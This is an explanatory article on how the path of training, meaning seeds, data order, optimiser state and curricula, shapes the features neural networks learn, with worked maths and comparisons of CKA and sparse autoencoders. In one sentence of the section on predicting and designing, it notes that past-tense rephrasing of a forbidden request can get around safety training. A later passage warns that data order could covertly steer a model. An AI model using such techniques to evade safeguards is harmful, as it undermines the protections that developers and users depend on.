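# How the Path of Training Shapes the Features a Neural Network Learns

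## What a training path is, and why interpretability might depend on it

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. A language model has millions or billions of weights, and training sets them automatically. Training usually starts from random values and changes them in small steps until the network performs its task well. The training path is the sequence of values the weights take along the way. Factors such as the starting values, the order of the training examples, and any change to the network or its goal partway through affect this path.

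Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained network, and most of it examines finished networks. If the path of training affects a network's internals, then some of what researchers find there is explained by the network's training history, and a different path might have produced a network that is easier to understand. Neither conclusion follows if training produces much the same network whatever path it takes.

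### Inside a trained network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin".

Language models acquire this ability by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. The loss is the number that measures how wrong the predictions are, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives "Austin" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 on that word, and at 0.9 the loss falls to about 0.11. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers it. For each weight, it computes which direction of change would reduce the loss on a small batch of examples, and it moves the weight slightly that way:

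*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η ∇L(*w*ₜ; *B*ₜ)

Here *w*ₜ stands for all the weights after step *t*, *B*ₜ for the batch, L for the loss and η for the step size. Large models use refinements of this rule, but in all of them each step begins where the previous one ended. The final weights therefore depend on the starting weights and on the contents and order of the batches. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Different paths give different weights, but two networks with different weights can still compute the same function, so experiments are needed to find out whether the path affects what the network computes.

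When a network processes the Dallas prompt, each neuron takes a value called its activation, and these activations together form the network's representation of the prompt. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in the space of possible activations. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Dallas, Texas and the concept of a capital. A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform an identifiable computation. In the Dallas circuit, the Dallas features promoted the Texas features, which combined with the "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin".

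Features often don't correspond to single neurons, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network encodes more features than it has neurons by giving them slightly overlapping directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cautions that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can respond to unrelated things even in a network with enough neurons for every feature. Lindsey and colleagues got around this problem by training a more readable substitute, with 30 million features, to imitate part of Claude. The circuit they found in the substitute was only a hypothesis about Claude until they tested it on Claude itself.

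Two common tests are ablation and activation patching. In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and see which behaviour fails. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version that pushed features to negative values. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave completions that were not capitals. Activation patching overwrites activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this. They turned down the Texas features and turned on the California features they had found by using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

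They also found that the two-step circuit worked alongside a shortcut from the prompt to "Austin". One network could rely mostly on the shortcut and another on the two steps, and both would answer "Austin". The California swap would distinguish them, and so might a question about a small town that the training text seldom mentions.

### What "the same endpoint" can mean

Comparisons between training paths usually start from two networks that ended in the same place, and the phrase has at least three meanings.

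Equal loss is the weakest sense in which two networks can be the same. Loss and accuracy are both averages over many examples, so two networks can match on either and still get different examples wrong. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with the same weights, trained on two earlier tasks in opposite orders, and then went through an identical final phase. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but they still disagreed on about 3% of predictions.

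Equal behaviour on all inputs is a much stronger condition, and nobody can check it for a language model because there are far too many possible inputs. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a case small enough to check. Their networks take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, so a single picture shows everything the network does. One such network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by picking the ones they liked. The researchers converted it to a standard layered form, then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same architecture to copy the picture. The two pictures looked identical, but the networks differed inside. The bred network built the skull from symmetric parts, with separate neurons for features such as the eyes and the mouth, while the copy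 was a patchwork in which symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing one weight of the bred network could open the skull's mouth, whereas such changes to the copy only distorted the image.

The hidden difference matters once training resumes. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained networks of both kinds on part of their input range. The well-organised networks lost much less of what they had learned about the rest, provided the new material suited their organisation. So networks that behave identically can still differ internally. But the skull pair is weak evidence about the effect of training paths, because the two networks came from different search methods, one of which used human taste and added neurons as it went.

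The remaining meaning is equal architecture, total data and final objective. Here the experimenter fixes the ingredients and lets the outcome vary, and this is the comparison that isolates the path. Its weakness is that the two networks may finish with different losses, in which case an internal difference may only reflect that one of them learned the task better. Mutlu's design deals with this by fixing the ingredients and then also checking accuracy. Other designs fix less:

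| Experiment | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with different seeds | Architecture, total data, objective | Starting weights, order of batches |
| A tiny disturbance early in a run | All of the above, and the seed | One nudge to the weights |
| Reordered data | Architecture and final objective; total data only if the amounts match | Order of the examples |
| Checkpoints before and after grokking (generalisation long after a network has fitted its training data) | Near-equal loss on the training data | Length of training, behaviour on new data |
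| Checkpoints of one language model | Architecture and objective, but no shared endpoint | Length of training |
| A warm start (from weights already trained on something else) against a fresh start | Architecture, final data, final objective | Earlier training, and so total data |
| Growing the network or switching its objective | Final architecture and final objective | Everything before the change, often including total computation |
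| Networks that draw the same picture | Behaviour on all inputs, architecture | Search method |

### Chance and choice

Training paths can differ because of the schedule someone chose or because of the random seed, and the seed's effect can be large. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small disturbances at the start of training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, although this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. Two runs under different schedules would therefore differ somewhat even if the schedule had no effect. To attribute a difference to the schedule, an experimenter needs to run several seeds under each schedule and find that runs differ more between schedules than between seeds.

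Researchers can also use chance variation to study models. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, explained the method in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). If a structure and a behaviour correlate across many random starts, with everything else held constant, they are probably linked. This is stronger evidence than a single finished model can provide.

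### High and low path dependence

An inductive bias is a training method's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an Alignment Forum post, defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to how it was trained, including the dynamics and small details of training. Although this definition mentions only behaviour, the post also applies it to circuits and representations. It treats path dependence as a cluster of properties that probably occur together, but acknowledges that this is a guess.

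At the high extreme of path dependence, the circuits that form early differ from run to run, survive to the end of training and determine what the model becomes. One suggested mechanism is that early features remove the training signal for competing features that would form later. Suppose the shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" forms first. Once it gives the right answer, the loss on that sentence is close to zero, so gradient descent has little left to correct and the two-step circuit may never develop. At the low extreme, the order in which circuits form doesn't affect the result. A more general circuit eventually replaces the shortcut, and separate runs end up with similar models.

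The two extremes of path dependence require different ways of predicting off-distribution behaviour, meaning behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. When path dependence is high, a forecaster has to know what the network learned first. Inspecting the network halfway through training is a good guide to the final model, but another laboratory's run with slightly different settings is not. When path dependence is low, the other laboratory's run is a good guide, and it might even be enough to compare the possible solutions on some fixed measure, such as how few components each one needs. The halfway inspection is no longer useful, because late training may rebuild whatever it examined. This matters for safety if some property, such as honest question-answering, can only be checked while a model is still fairly simple.

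The post leaves open whether consistency over time and consistency between runs trade off in this way. They don't have to, because every run might learn the same circuits in the same order and keep them all.

One commenter on the post proposed "low path-dependence for loss, moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours". This is plausible, since many different internal arrangements can reach the same loss, and Mutlu's digit networks fit the description. Another commenter cited the regular timing with which induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns, appear in different models as evidence against path dependence. A third doubted that one answer could cover all training processes, and pointed out that low path dependence is the harder claim to establish because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on nearly every input.

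In a further exchange, one participant expected almost no path dependence in most current architectures, given how well results replicate. Another described a small network, two layers deep and 500 neurons wide, trained on toy data. Penalising large weights for only the first 100 steps or so changed the network's boundary between classes, and the change persisted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended. This participant suggested that nearly all random starts might lead to one outcome, while a simple deliberate intervention leads to another. The reply was that this is probably true but should not be called path dependence, because the path hardly matters across ordinary random seeds. The effect of deliberate interventions is still what matters to anyone designing a training schedule.

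### Structures left over from development

Saphra had made a more general case for studying training in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient. The title is her name for studying only a network's final state. She draws an analogy with evolutionary biology, where a trait may make sense only in light of its history. A structure in a finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may have needed an earlier structure in order to form, or it may be a side effect of training that never did anything. Vestigial structures are plausible in language models because these models behave much like simple statistics over short runs of words early in training and learn grammatical patterns later. Neurons selective for a single class of image are an actual example of such leftovers in image classifiers.

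Saphra doubts that ablation is enough to show whether a structure matters. It puts the network in a state that may never have occurred in training, so the network may behave erratically whether or not the structure is part of its main strategy. She told Quanta Magazine that a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French may simply interact strongly with much of the rest of the model.

She gives an example from her own work. Her co-authors had fine-tuned text classifiers with many seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that the runs had entered separate basins, regions of weight space with low loss surrounded by higher loss. But one cluster might have consisted of slower runs that would later join the other, and they could not tell which explanation was right from the final models alone. They settled the question with checkpoints saved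 during training, which showed that models central to a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others crossed to the better cluster.

Saphra proposes only that researchers repeat any analysis of a finished model on several checkpoints from its training. She grants that causal claims still need interventions, and that simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, need no history. Her argument does not require path dependence. If every run passed through the same stages and kept the same leftovers from them, training history would still explain the model's structure, even though reshuffling the data changed nothing.

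### Predicting, intervening and designing

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Saphra co-wrote, turns this outlook into a programme. It measures progress by three abilities. Prediction means forecasting a property of a model before its training run finishes, and ideally before it begins. Intervention means noticing during a run that it is likely to produce an undesirable property and redirecting it. Design means choosing the properties in advance and constructing a procedure that reliably produces them, for example a schedule that yields the two-step route to "Austin" instead of the shortcut. Each ability requires the ones before it. So far, only predicting loss is routine, thanks to scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to model size and computation.

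We can design a network's internals through its training schedule only if they depend on the schedule, and the results will be reliable only if the internals don't vary much with the random seed.

Biderman and colleagues respond to several opposing views. The main one is that AI needs no deeper theory, because large experiments, benchmarks and repairs after training are enough as long as systems keep improving. They concede that this approach has succeeded, but reply that engineers cannot anticipate failures without predictive theories, and that what works at one scale gives limited guidance at the next. A related view from safety research is that deployed models need protection now, whatever science may offer later. Biderman and colleagues accept the need for short-term repairs but blame the habit of patching for many recurring failures. Others think networks are too complex or too random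 for theory. They answer that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes. They are also wary of leaving the science to automated AI research, which could improve models without improving people's understanding of them.

The evidence against patching is good. Further training on harmless data can undo a model's safety training, and putting a forbidden request in the past tense can get around it. But this doesn't mean that changes made during training would hold up better, and for most properties nobody has yet shown that they do. The engineering view is also more practical, because developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. Most controlled experiments on training paths therefore use small networks.

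## How weights keep or lose a record of earlier training

The smallest network that can keep a permanent trace of its training path has two weights. It multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, so an input of 1 gives the output *w*₁*w*₂. If the target is 1, the squared-error loss is

L = ½(*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)²

Any two weights whose product is 1 fit the target perfectly. The solutions therefore form a curve, and the path determines where on the curve training stops.

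Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Writing *e* for the error *w*₁*w*₂ − 1, the weights move at the rates

d*w*₁/d*t* = −*e* *w*₂  and  d*w*₂/d*t* = −*e* *w*₁

Multiplying the first equation by 2*w*₁ and the second by 2*w*₂ shows that *w*₁² and *w*₂² both change at the rate −2*e* *w*₁*w*₂. Their difference, *c* = *w*₁² − *w*₂², therefore stays constant throughout training.

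A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) has *c* = 0 and ends at (1, 1). A run that starts at (2, 1) has *c* = 3 and ends near (1.82, 0.55). The two finished networks compute the same function, and more training on the same target changes neither of them. The difference matters little for interpretability, because both networks compute the answer the same way and only divide the multiplication differently between the two weights. But it affects later learning, because if the target changes, the output at first moves at a rate proportional to *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is 2 for the first network and about 3.6 for the second.

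Weight decay, a standard part of training, pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. It adds −λ*w*₁ and −λ*w*₂ to the two rates, and the same algebra then gives d*c*/d*t* = −2λ*c*, so

*c*(*t*) = *c*(0) exp(−2λ*t*)

The record fades slowly, and for λ below 1 both runs end with each weight equal to √(1 − λ). With λ = 0.01, the run from (2, 1) brings its output within 1% of the target after two units of time. By then *c* has lost only 4% of its value, so stopping training when the loss levelled off would keep almost the whole record. *c* takes about 35 units to halve.

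### Why the order of two updates matters

Real training takes finite steps on different batches. Let *g*_A and *g*_B be the gradients of two batches at the current weights *w*, and let *H*_A and *H*_B be their matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. A step on batch A moves the weights to *w* − η*g*_A. At that new point the gradient of batch B is no longer *g*_B but approximately *g*_B − η*H*_B*g*_A. The two orders therefore lead to

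A then B: *w* − η*g*_A − η*g*_B + η²*H*_B*g*_A

B then A: *w* − η*g*_A − η*g*_B + η²*H*_A*g*_B

and the difference between them is

η²(*H*_B*g*_A − *H*_A*g*_B)

with an error of order η³. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves this for smooth losses and small enough steps. Mathematicians know the expression in brackets as a Lie bracket. A LessWrong post, *the training example Lie bracket*, reports computing it for pairs of examples in a working network. Order mattered more for the features that the loss function modelled badly, and the post suggests that the bad modelling was the cause.

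We can check the formula on the two-weight network. Suppose its weights start at (1, 1), batch A has target 1, batch B has target 2, and η is 0.1. Training on A and then B moves the weights to (1.1, 1.1), while training on B and then A moves them to about (1.077, 1.077). Each weight differs by about 0.023 between the two orders, close to the 0.02 that the formula predicts. With η = 0.01, the difference shrinks to about 0.0002.

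The effect is negligible when steps are small, or when a step on either batch hardly changes the other's gradient. It also tends to average out if the data is reshuffled on every pass, because the sum of displacements in unrelated directions grows only as the square root of their number. If the order repeats, the displacements may all point the same way, and their sum then grows in proportion to their number.

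A tiny displacement can still have a large effect near the boundary between two basins. In the two-weight network the solutions lie on two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and gradient flow never changes the sign of *w*₁ + *w*₂. A run from (0.101, −0.1) therefore ends near (1, 1), and a run from (0.099, −0.1) ends near (−1, −1). The straight line between those endpoints passes through (0, 0), where the loss is ½. (A low loss all along such a line is called linear mode connectivity, and researchers use it to find out when larger networks commit to a basin.)

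A Hugging Face model card, *Grokking on modular addition*, describes a possible real case. Two runs with the same settings, seed and data learned different sets of internal features, four in one and five in the other. The author attributes this to differences in GPU rounding that were amplified over 40,000 steps. The evidence is a single pair of runs and the explanation is untested, but it is consistent with the sensitivity to tiny early disturbances that Kwok and colleagues measured.

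Sweeney also tested how far ahead the formula can predict. The task was to predict which of two datasets a language model should train on first to get the lower loss on a third. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In instruction tuning, the predictions were right 98.1% of the time with one step per dataset and 73.1% with 20. In 1,020 trials with Llama models, accuracy was 81.5% at 20 steps and 65.3% at 50. The main experiments trained only a small part of each network. The formula explains the immediate effect of order well, but it cannot forecast the outcome of a run of many thousands of steps.

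### Other carriers of memory

A unit that stops responding can also preserve the effect of earlier training. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. If a large update makes that input negative for every training example, the unit's output is always zero and so is the gradient on its incoming weights. Gradient descent then can't revive the unit by adjusting those weights, although changes in earlier layers may revive it by altering its inputs. Such units are one suspected reason why trained networks sometimes learn new data less well than newly initialized networks.

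The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, often stores information about past gradients separately from the weights. AdamW, a common choice for language models, updates the weights using a running average of recent gradients, known as momentum. If each step multiplies the old average by β, a gradient's influence on the average halves every log 0.5 / log β steps, or about every 7 steps for β = 0.9. AdamW also keeps a running average of squared gradients, usually with β = 0.999, which gives a half-life of about 690 steps.

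Momentum makes order matter more because, within a short window, the first batch's gradient has many steps to move the weights and the last batch's has only one. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculates that in a 16-step window of AdamW with β = 0.9, the first gradient counts for 0.815 and the last for 0.100. The effect of reordering is then proportional to the learning rate η instead of η². Measurements on the language model Pythia-1B agreed, giving exponents of 0.998 with momentum and 1.988 without it. Part of this effect is only timing, since momentum applies the rest of each gradient in later steps, but it can still mislead comparisons of short runs. When Sweeney compared two mixtures of mathematics and code as training data for a Llama model, the choice of shuffle reversed the result in up to 44% of cases.

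*Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested optimiser memory in image classifiers. The researchers trained two copies of a network for a few steps on the same images with different distortions, then trained both identically in a second phase. The gap between the copies' predictions grew during the second phase, and it grew more with higher momentum. When the researchers reset the optimiser before that phase but left the weights unchanged, the growth collapsed. This is good evidence that the optimiser carried the effect, at least over a few steps.

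The same two researchers also wrote a survey of the subject, *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026), which sorts memory by its source, its lifetime, and whether anyone can see or reset it. The main sources differ widely:

| Source of memory | Typical lifetime | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser's running averages | Tens to hundreds of steps | Reset them |
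| Order of the data | About one epoch (a full pass through the data), longer under a curriculum | Reshuffle |
| Running activation statistics, in networks with batch normalisation | Across updates and into evaluation | Re-estimate them |
| A queue of stored representations | Queue length divided by batch size, in steps | Empty the queue |
| A slowly updated "teacher" copy of the network | Many steps, sometimes several phases | Reset the copy |
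| The route through weight space | Possibly the rest of training | Nothing to reset |

The survey formally defines training as having memory when the next update depends on history beyond the current weights and batch. Taken literally, this definition excludes the *c* of the two-weight network, because *c* is entirely contained in the weights, even though the survey counts the route through weight space as a source of memory. The route is the hardest source to measure. To measure the others, the survey recommends pairs of runs with the same seed that differ only in whether one piece of state is reset or carried over. It finds that the field has no standard method for measuring how much each source matters.

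### What erases the record

Weight decay removes some records of earlier training but not others. It shrinks *c*, but it doesn't change the sign of *w*₁ + *w*₂, so a network in the negative basin stays there. It also may not reactivate a silent unit. If it shrinks the unit's incoming weights and bias in proportion, the unit's negative input moves closer to zero but stays negative.

A high learning rate η can erase *c* even without weight decay, because each finite step multiplies *c* by 1 − η²*e*². At η = 0.01, the first step from (2, 1) removes only 0.01% of *c*. At η = 0.7, two steps take *c* from 3 to about −0.2, and the run ends near (0.95, 1.05), close to the balanced solution. The run could not have settled at (1.82, 0.55) at this learning rate. Gradient descent is stable at a minimum only if η is less than 2 divided by the largest curvature there, which is 3.6 at that point, so η would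 have to be below about 0.55.

Gradient noise keeps this erosion going after the network has fitted its data. Without noise, the error falls to zero and *c* stops changing. If the target jitters around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error never vanishes, and at η = 0.1 *c* halves roughly every 6,000 steps. Noise also keeps a network from settling at one point inside a basin. *How Iteration Composition Influences Convergence and Stability in Deep Learning* shows that, near a minimum, ordinary training on batches generally converges to a distribution of weights. Updates there bring nearby weight settings closer together, so the effects of old batches fade and recent batches determine where the network is in that distribution.

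Weights lose the record of earlier training most completely when the loss is convex and has one minimum. If a single weight *v* replaces the product *w*₁*w*₂, the loss becomes ½(*v* − 1)², and every run ends at *v* = 1 if it trains for long enough at a suitable learning rate. The order of the batches still affects how quickly a run gets there.

### When a curriculum's benefit survives

This contrast between speed and endpoint is central to *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021), which presents a theory of curricula, or deliberate orders of training data. A single-layer "student" network learns to reproduce the yes-or-no labels given by a fixed "teacher". The labels depend on only some of the inputs, half of them in most of the analysis, and the student has to learn which ones. In easy examples the irrelevant inputs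 are all zero, and in hard examples they vary as much as the relevant ones. The researchers compared easy-first, hard-first and shuffled orders, using equations for the average behaviour of very large networks.

When the student saw each example once and the researchers tuned the settings for each order, easy-first training beat shuffling. It sped up learning but improved final accuracy only modestly. The ranking also depended on the starting weights, and hard-first training did best when these were large. The researchers suggest that such dependence may explain why earlier studies disagreed about which order to recommend.

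The benefit disappeared when the student trained to convergence on the easy examples and then on the hard ones. Each phase minimised a convex loss with a single minimum, so the hard examples alone determined the final weights and the easy phase left no trace. To prevent this, the researchers added a term to the second phase's loss:

(γ₁₂/2) ‖*W*₂ − *W*₁‖²

*W*₁ denotes the weights at the end of the easy phase, *W*₂ the weights being trained, and γ₁₂ how strongly the term pulls *W*₂ towards *W*₁. The term has the same form as weight decay, but it pulls the weights towards the earlier solution instead of towards zero. When the term was included and γ₁₂ was tuned, easy-first training nearly always gave the best accuracy, followed by hard-first and then shuffling. It helped most when few inputs were relevant and the share of easy examples was similar to the share of relevant inputs. When more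 than half of the inputs were relevant, splitting the data into phases could do more harm than good.

A small experiment with photographs gave a similar result. A single-layer network had to classify the left-hand image of a pair and ignore the right-hand one, whose contrast determined the difficulty. A tied curriculum improved accuracy, especially when most examples were easy.

These results may not extend to deep networks, whose losses are non-convex. An early phase of training could leave a deep network's weights in a different basin even with no tie between phases. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that common learning rates and training lengths may erase this effect in practice, which could explain why curricula often bring little benefit on standard datasets.

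### An experiment that varied only the order

LeDoux (2026) reports a much larger effect in *The Order Is The Message*. The task was addition modulo 9,973, which works like adding hours on a clock with 9,973 hours. The network was a two-layer transformer, a small version of the type used in language models, and it trained on 300,000 sums, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. Four runs used the same starting weights, examples and settings (AdamW with weight decay of 0.1) and differed only in the order of the examples.

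Networks can solve this task by placing each number at an angle on a circle, since adding angles wraps around just as the sums do. A frequency is how many times the angle goes around the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 9,972. A network usually combines several frequencies, and these are the features that LeDoux tracked.

| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new sums | Strongest early frequency |
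|---|---|---|
| Sorted so that the first number rises in steps of 99, repeated every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 487 | 101 |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 | 2,205 |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs | None clear |
| Sorted by answer, repeated every epoch | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs, no better than chance | None clear |

Steps of 99 are linked to a frequency of 101 because 99 × 101 is 9,999, only slightly more than 9,973. Numbers 99 apart therefore sit within one degree of each other on that circle. Frequency 101 became the strongest by the third epoch, and it was the strongest with all six seeds LeDoux tried, each of which also drew a different set of training sums. Five of those six runs went on to generalise, as did all six runs with a repeated random order.

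The two successful orders isolate the effect of the path because they used the same ingredients and reached the same final accuracy. The networks still learned different frequencies, and 101 appeared with every seed. This is strong evidence that a schedule can determine which features a network learns, at least on this task.

LeDoux attributes the effect to the term *H*_B*g*_A from the order-swap formula, arguing that its contributions add up when the order repeats and cancel when the order is reshuffled. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. By LeDoux's measure, order accounted for 83–89% of the size of each epoch's average gradient in all four runs, including the two that failed, so this share can't explain which runs succeeded. Sweeney adds that a large share of the gradient need not produce a large difference in the final weights.

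Repeating an order fixes which examples share a batch as well as which batch comes next. In the run with steps of 99, a batch of 256 sums contained only eight or nine different first numbers, all close together on the frequency-101 circle. Similar examples within a batch might therefore have produced that frequency without any interaction between batches, which would be a simpler explanation. LeDoux acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Keeping the contents of each batch fixed and shuffling only the sequence of batches would separate them.

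The effects of order are probably smaller elsewhere, for several reasons. Any fixed order of the numbers on a clock contains some periodic pattern that is useful for clock arithmetic, and LeDoux accepts that other tasks may not have this advantage. The training data was also extremely scarce. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all sums in the training set, reshuffled runs generalised too, taking 253 epochs on average, against 230 for either repeated order. When weight decay was reduced from 0.1 to 0.01, the gap widened, with reshuffled runs taking 1,776 epochs and the repeated random order taking 1,206. LeDoux thinks order matters more when the examples alone provide a weaker signal. The result could also mean that weight decay erases some of the effect of order.

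Outside arithmetic, LeDoux cites GraB, a method that uses past gradients to choose the order of examples and trains faster than reshuffling on standard image and text tasks. This supports a general effect of order on training speed, but does not show whether order affects which features form. LeDoux also warns that whoever controls the order could steer a model in a way that an audit of the examples would not detect. The arithmetic result makes this plausible, but nobody has yet demonstrated such steering for the features of a large language model.

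The experiment also did not test whether the features persist after the schedule changes, because each run kept the same ordering schedule throughout. To test this, one could train with steps of 99 until frequency 101 dominates, then reshuffle every epoch and check whether that frequency remains.

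## Whether different runs end with the same features

In clock arithmetic, researchers can compare two networks by listing the frequencies each one uses. For most tasks, nobody knows in advance which features to look for. Researchers also can't match neurons by position, because the tenth neuron of one network need not correspond to the tenth neuron of another. They therefore use more general measures, each of which misses some differences and exaggerates others.

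### Comparing representations with CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which has become a standard measure. CKA avoids matching neurons by comparing how each network relates inputs to one another. Researchers give both networks the same inputs and record the activations in two tables, *X* and *Y*, with one row per input and one column per neuron. They shift each column so that its average is zero and then compute

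CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The dot product of two inputs' activations measures how similarly a network represents them. The numerator multiplies each pair's similarity in one network by its similarity in the other and adds up the results. The denominator scales the score to between 0 and 1, and it reaches 1 when the two sets of similarities are the same up to a constant factor.

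CKA stays the same when the neurons are reordered or the activation space is rotated or uniformly scaled. It changes when some directions are stretched more than others, even though the next layer can cancel the stretch exactly. If an invertible matrix *A* turns the activations *X* into *XA*, replacing the next layer's weights *W* with *A*⁻¹*W* leaves the output unchanged. A low score therefore need not mean that two networks use different algorithms. Suppose one network has 100 uncorrelated features of equal size, and another has the same features, but with one feature ten times larger. Their CKA is only 0.20, although rescaling that feature's weights in the next layer would make the networks compute the same thing.

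Two networks can also have a high CKA score even though some of their features differ. If they share one feature with a standard deviation of 10, and each also has an unrelated feature with a standard deviation of 1, their CKA is 0.9999. Some behaviour might still depend entirely on the smaller feature.

Kornblith and colleagues made CKA sensitive to stretching for two reasons. A measure that ignored every reversible linear change could not distinguish between representations with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Scale also affects training, because gradient descent learns along the largest directions first. In their tests, CKA correctly matched the layers of image classifiers trained from different starting weights, which earlier measures had failed to do. Wider networks were more alike, and early layers were similar even in networks trained on different datasets. But *The Geometry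 of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that Davari and colleagues found CKA can fall after changes that leave the classes just as easy to separate, so a lower score may not matter for the task.

### Feature extractors disagree about a single network

CKA gives one number for a whole layer and doesn't identify any features. To find those, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. For an activation vector *h* it computes

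*z* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)  and  *ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

where σ is a function that sets most entries of *z* to zero. Training makes *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. Each entry of *z* then measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of *W*_dec gives its direction.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether this procedure finds a unique list. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the autoencoder's seed. An algorithm then paired the features one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions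 score 1 and unrelated ones about 0).

Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders from different training runs on the same Pythia layer shared only 42% of their features. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features were still easy to interpret, including one for definite articles and similar words in legal language. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up the activations and does not list the features a model "truly" uses.

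Both autoencoders were trained on the same network, so none of the differences between their features came from the network's training. If a researcher trains one autoencoder on each of two networks and finds that 30% of the features match, the networks might still be identical. A fair comparison needs several autoencoders per network, to measure how much the features vary when the network stays the same.

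The percentages may overstate how serious the disagreement is. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and matched features by a looser rule that compared only decoder directions. A feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, but most features recurred in nearly all runs or nearly none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Unstable features from different seeds also lay in much the same low-dimensional regions, as if each autoencoder had used different axes for the same region. Comparing these regions may therefore be more reliable than comparing single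 features.

The amount of training data also affects whether runs find the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or fragments of words). In the model Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same features.

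### Twins that learned two tasks in opposite orders

Mutlu used CKA to compare the internal representations of the paired digit classifiers. One network in each pair had trained on the digits 0–4 for ten epochs and then on 5–9 for ten more, while the other had trained on them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits. Mutlu reset the optimiser before this final phase, so any lasting difference had to be in the weights.

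The history score measures how far apart the twins remained:

history score = 1 − (CKA_conv2 + CKA_fc1) / 2

The subscripts refer to the second convolutional layer and the fully connected layer after it. A score of 0 means perfect agreement.

| When Mutlu compared the twins | Pairs | Average history score |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as their accuracy matched | 16 | 0.139 |
| After 10,000 shared updates | 20 | 0.153 |
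| After 50,000 shared updates | 5 | 0.190 |
| Upright and rotated digits as the two tasks, as soon as accuracy matched | 5 | 0.162 |
| After 50,000 shared updates at a lower learning rate | 5 | 0.155 |
| The same, with units that never fully switch off | 5 | 0.115 |

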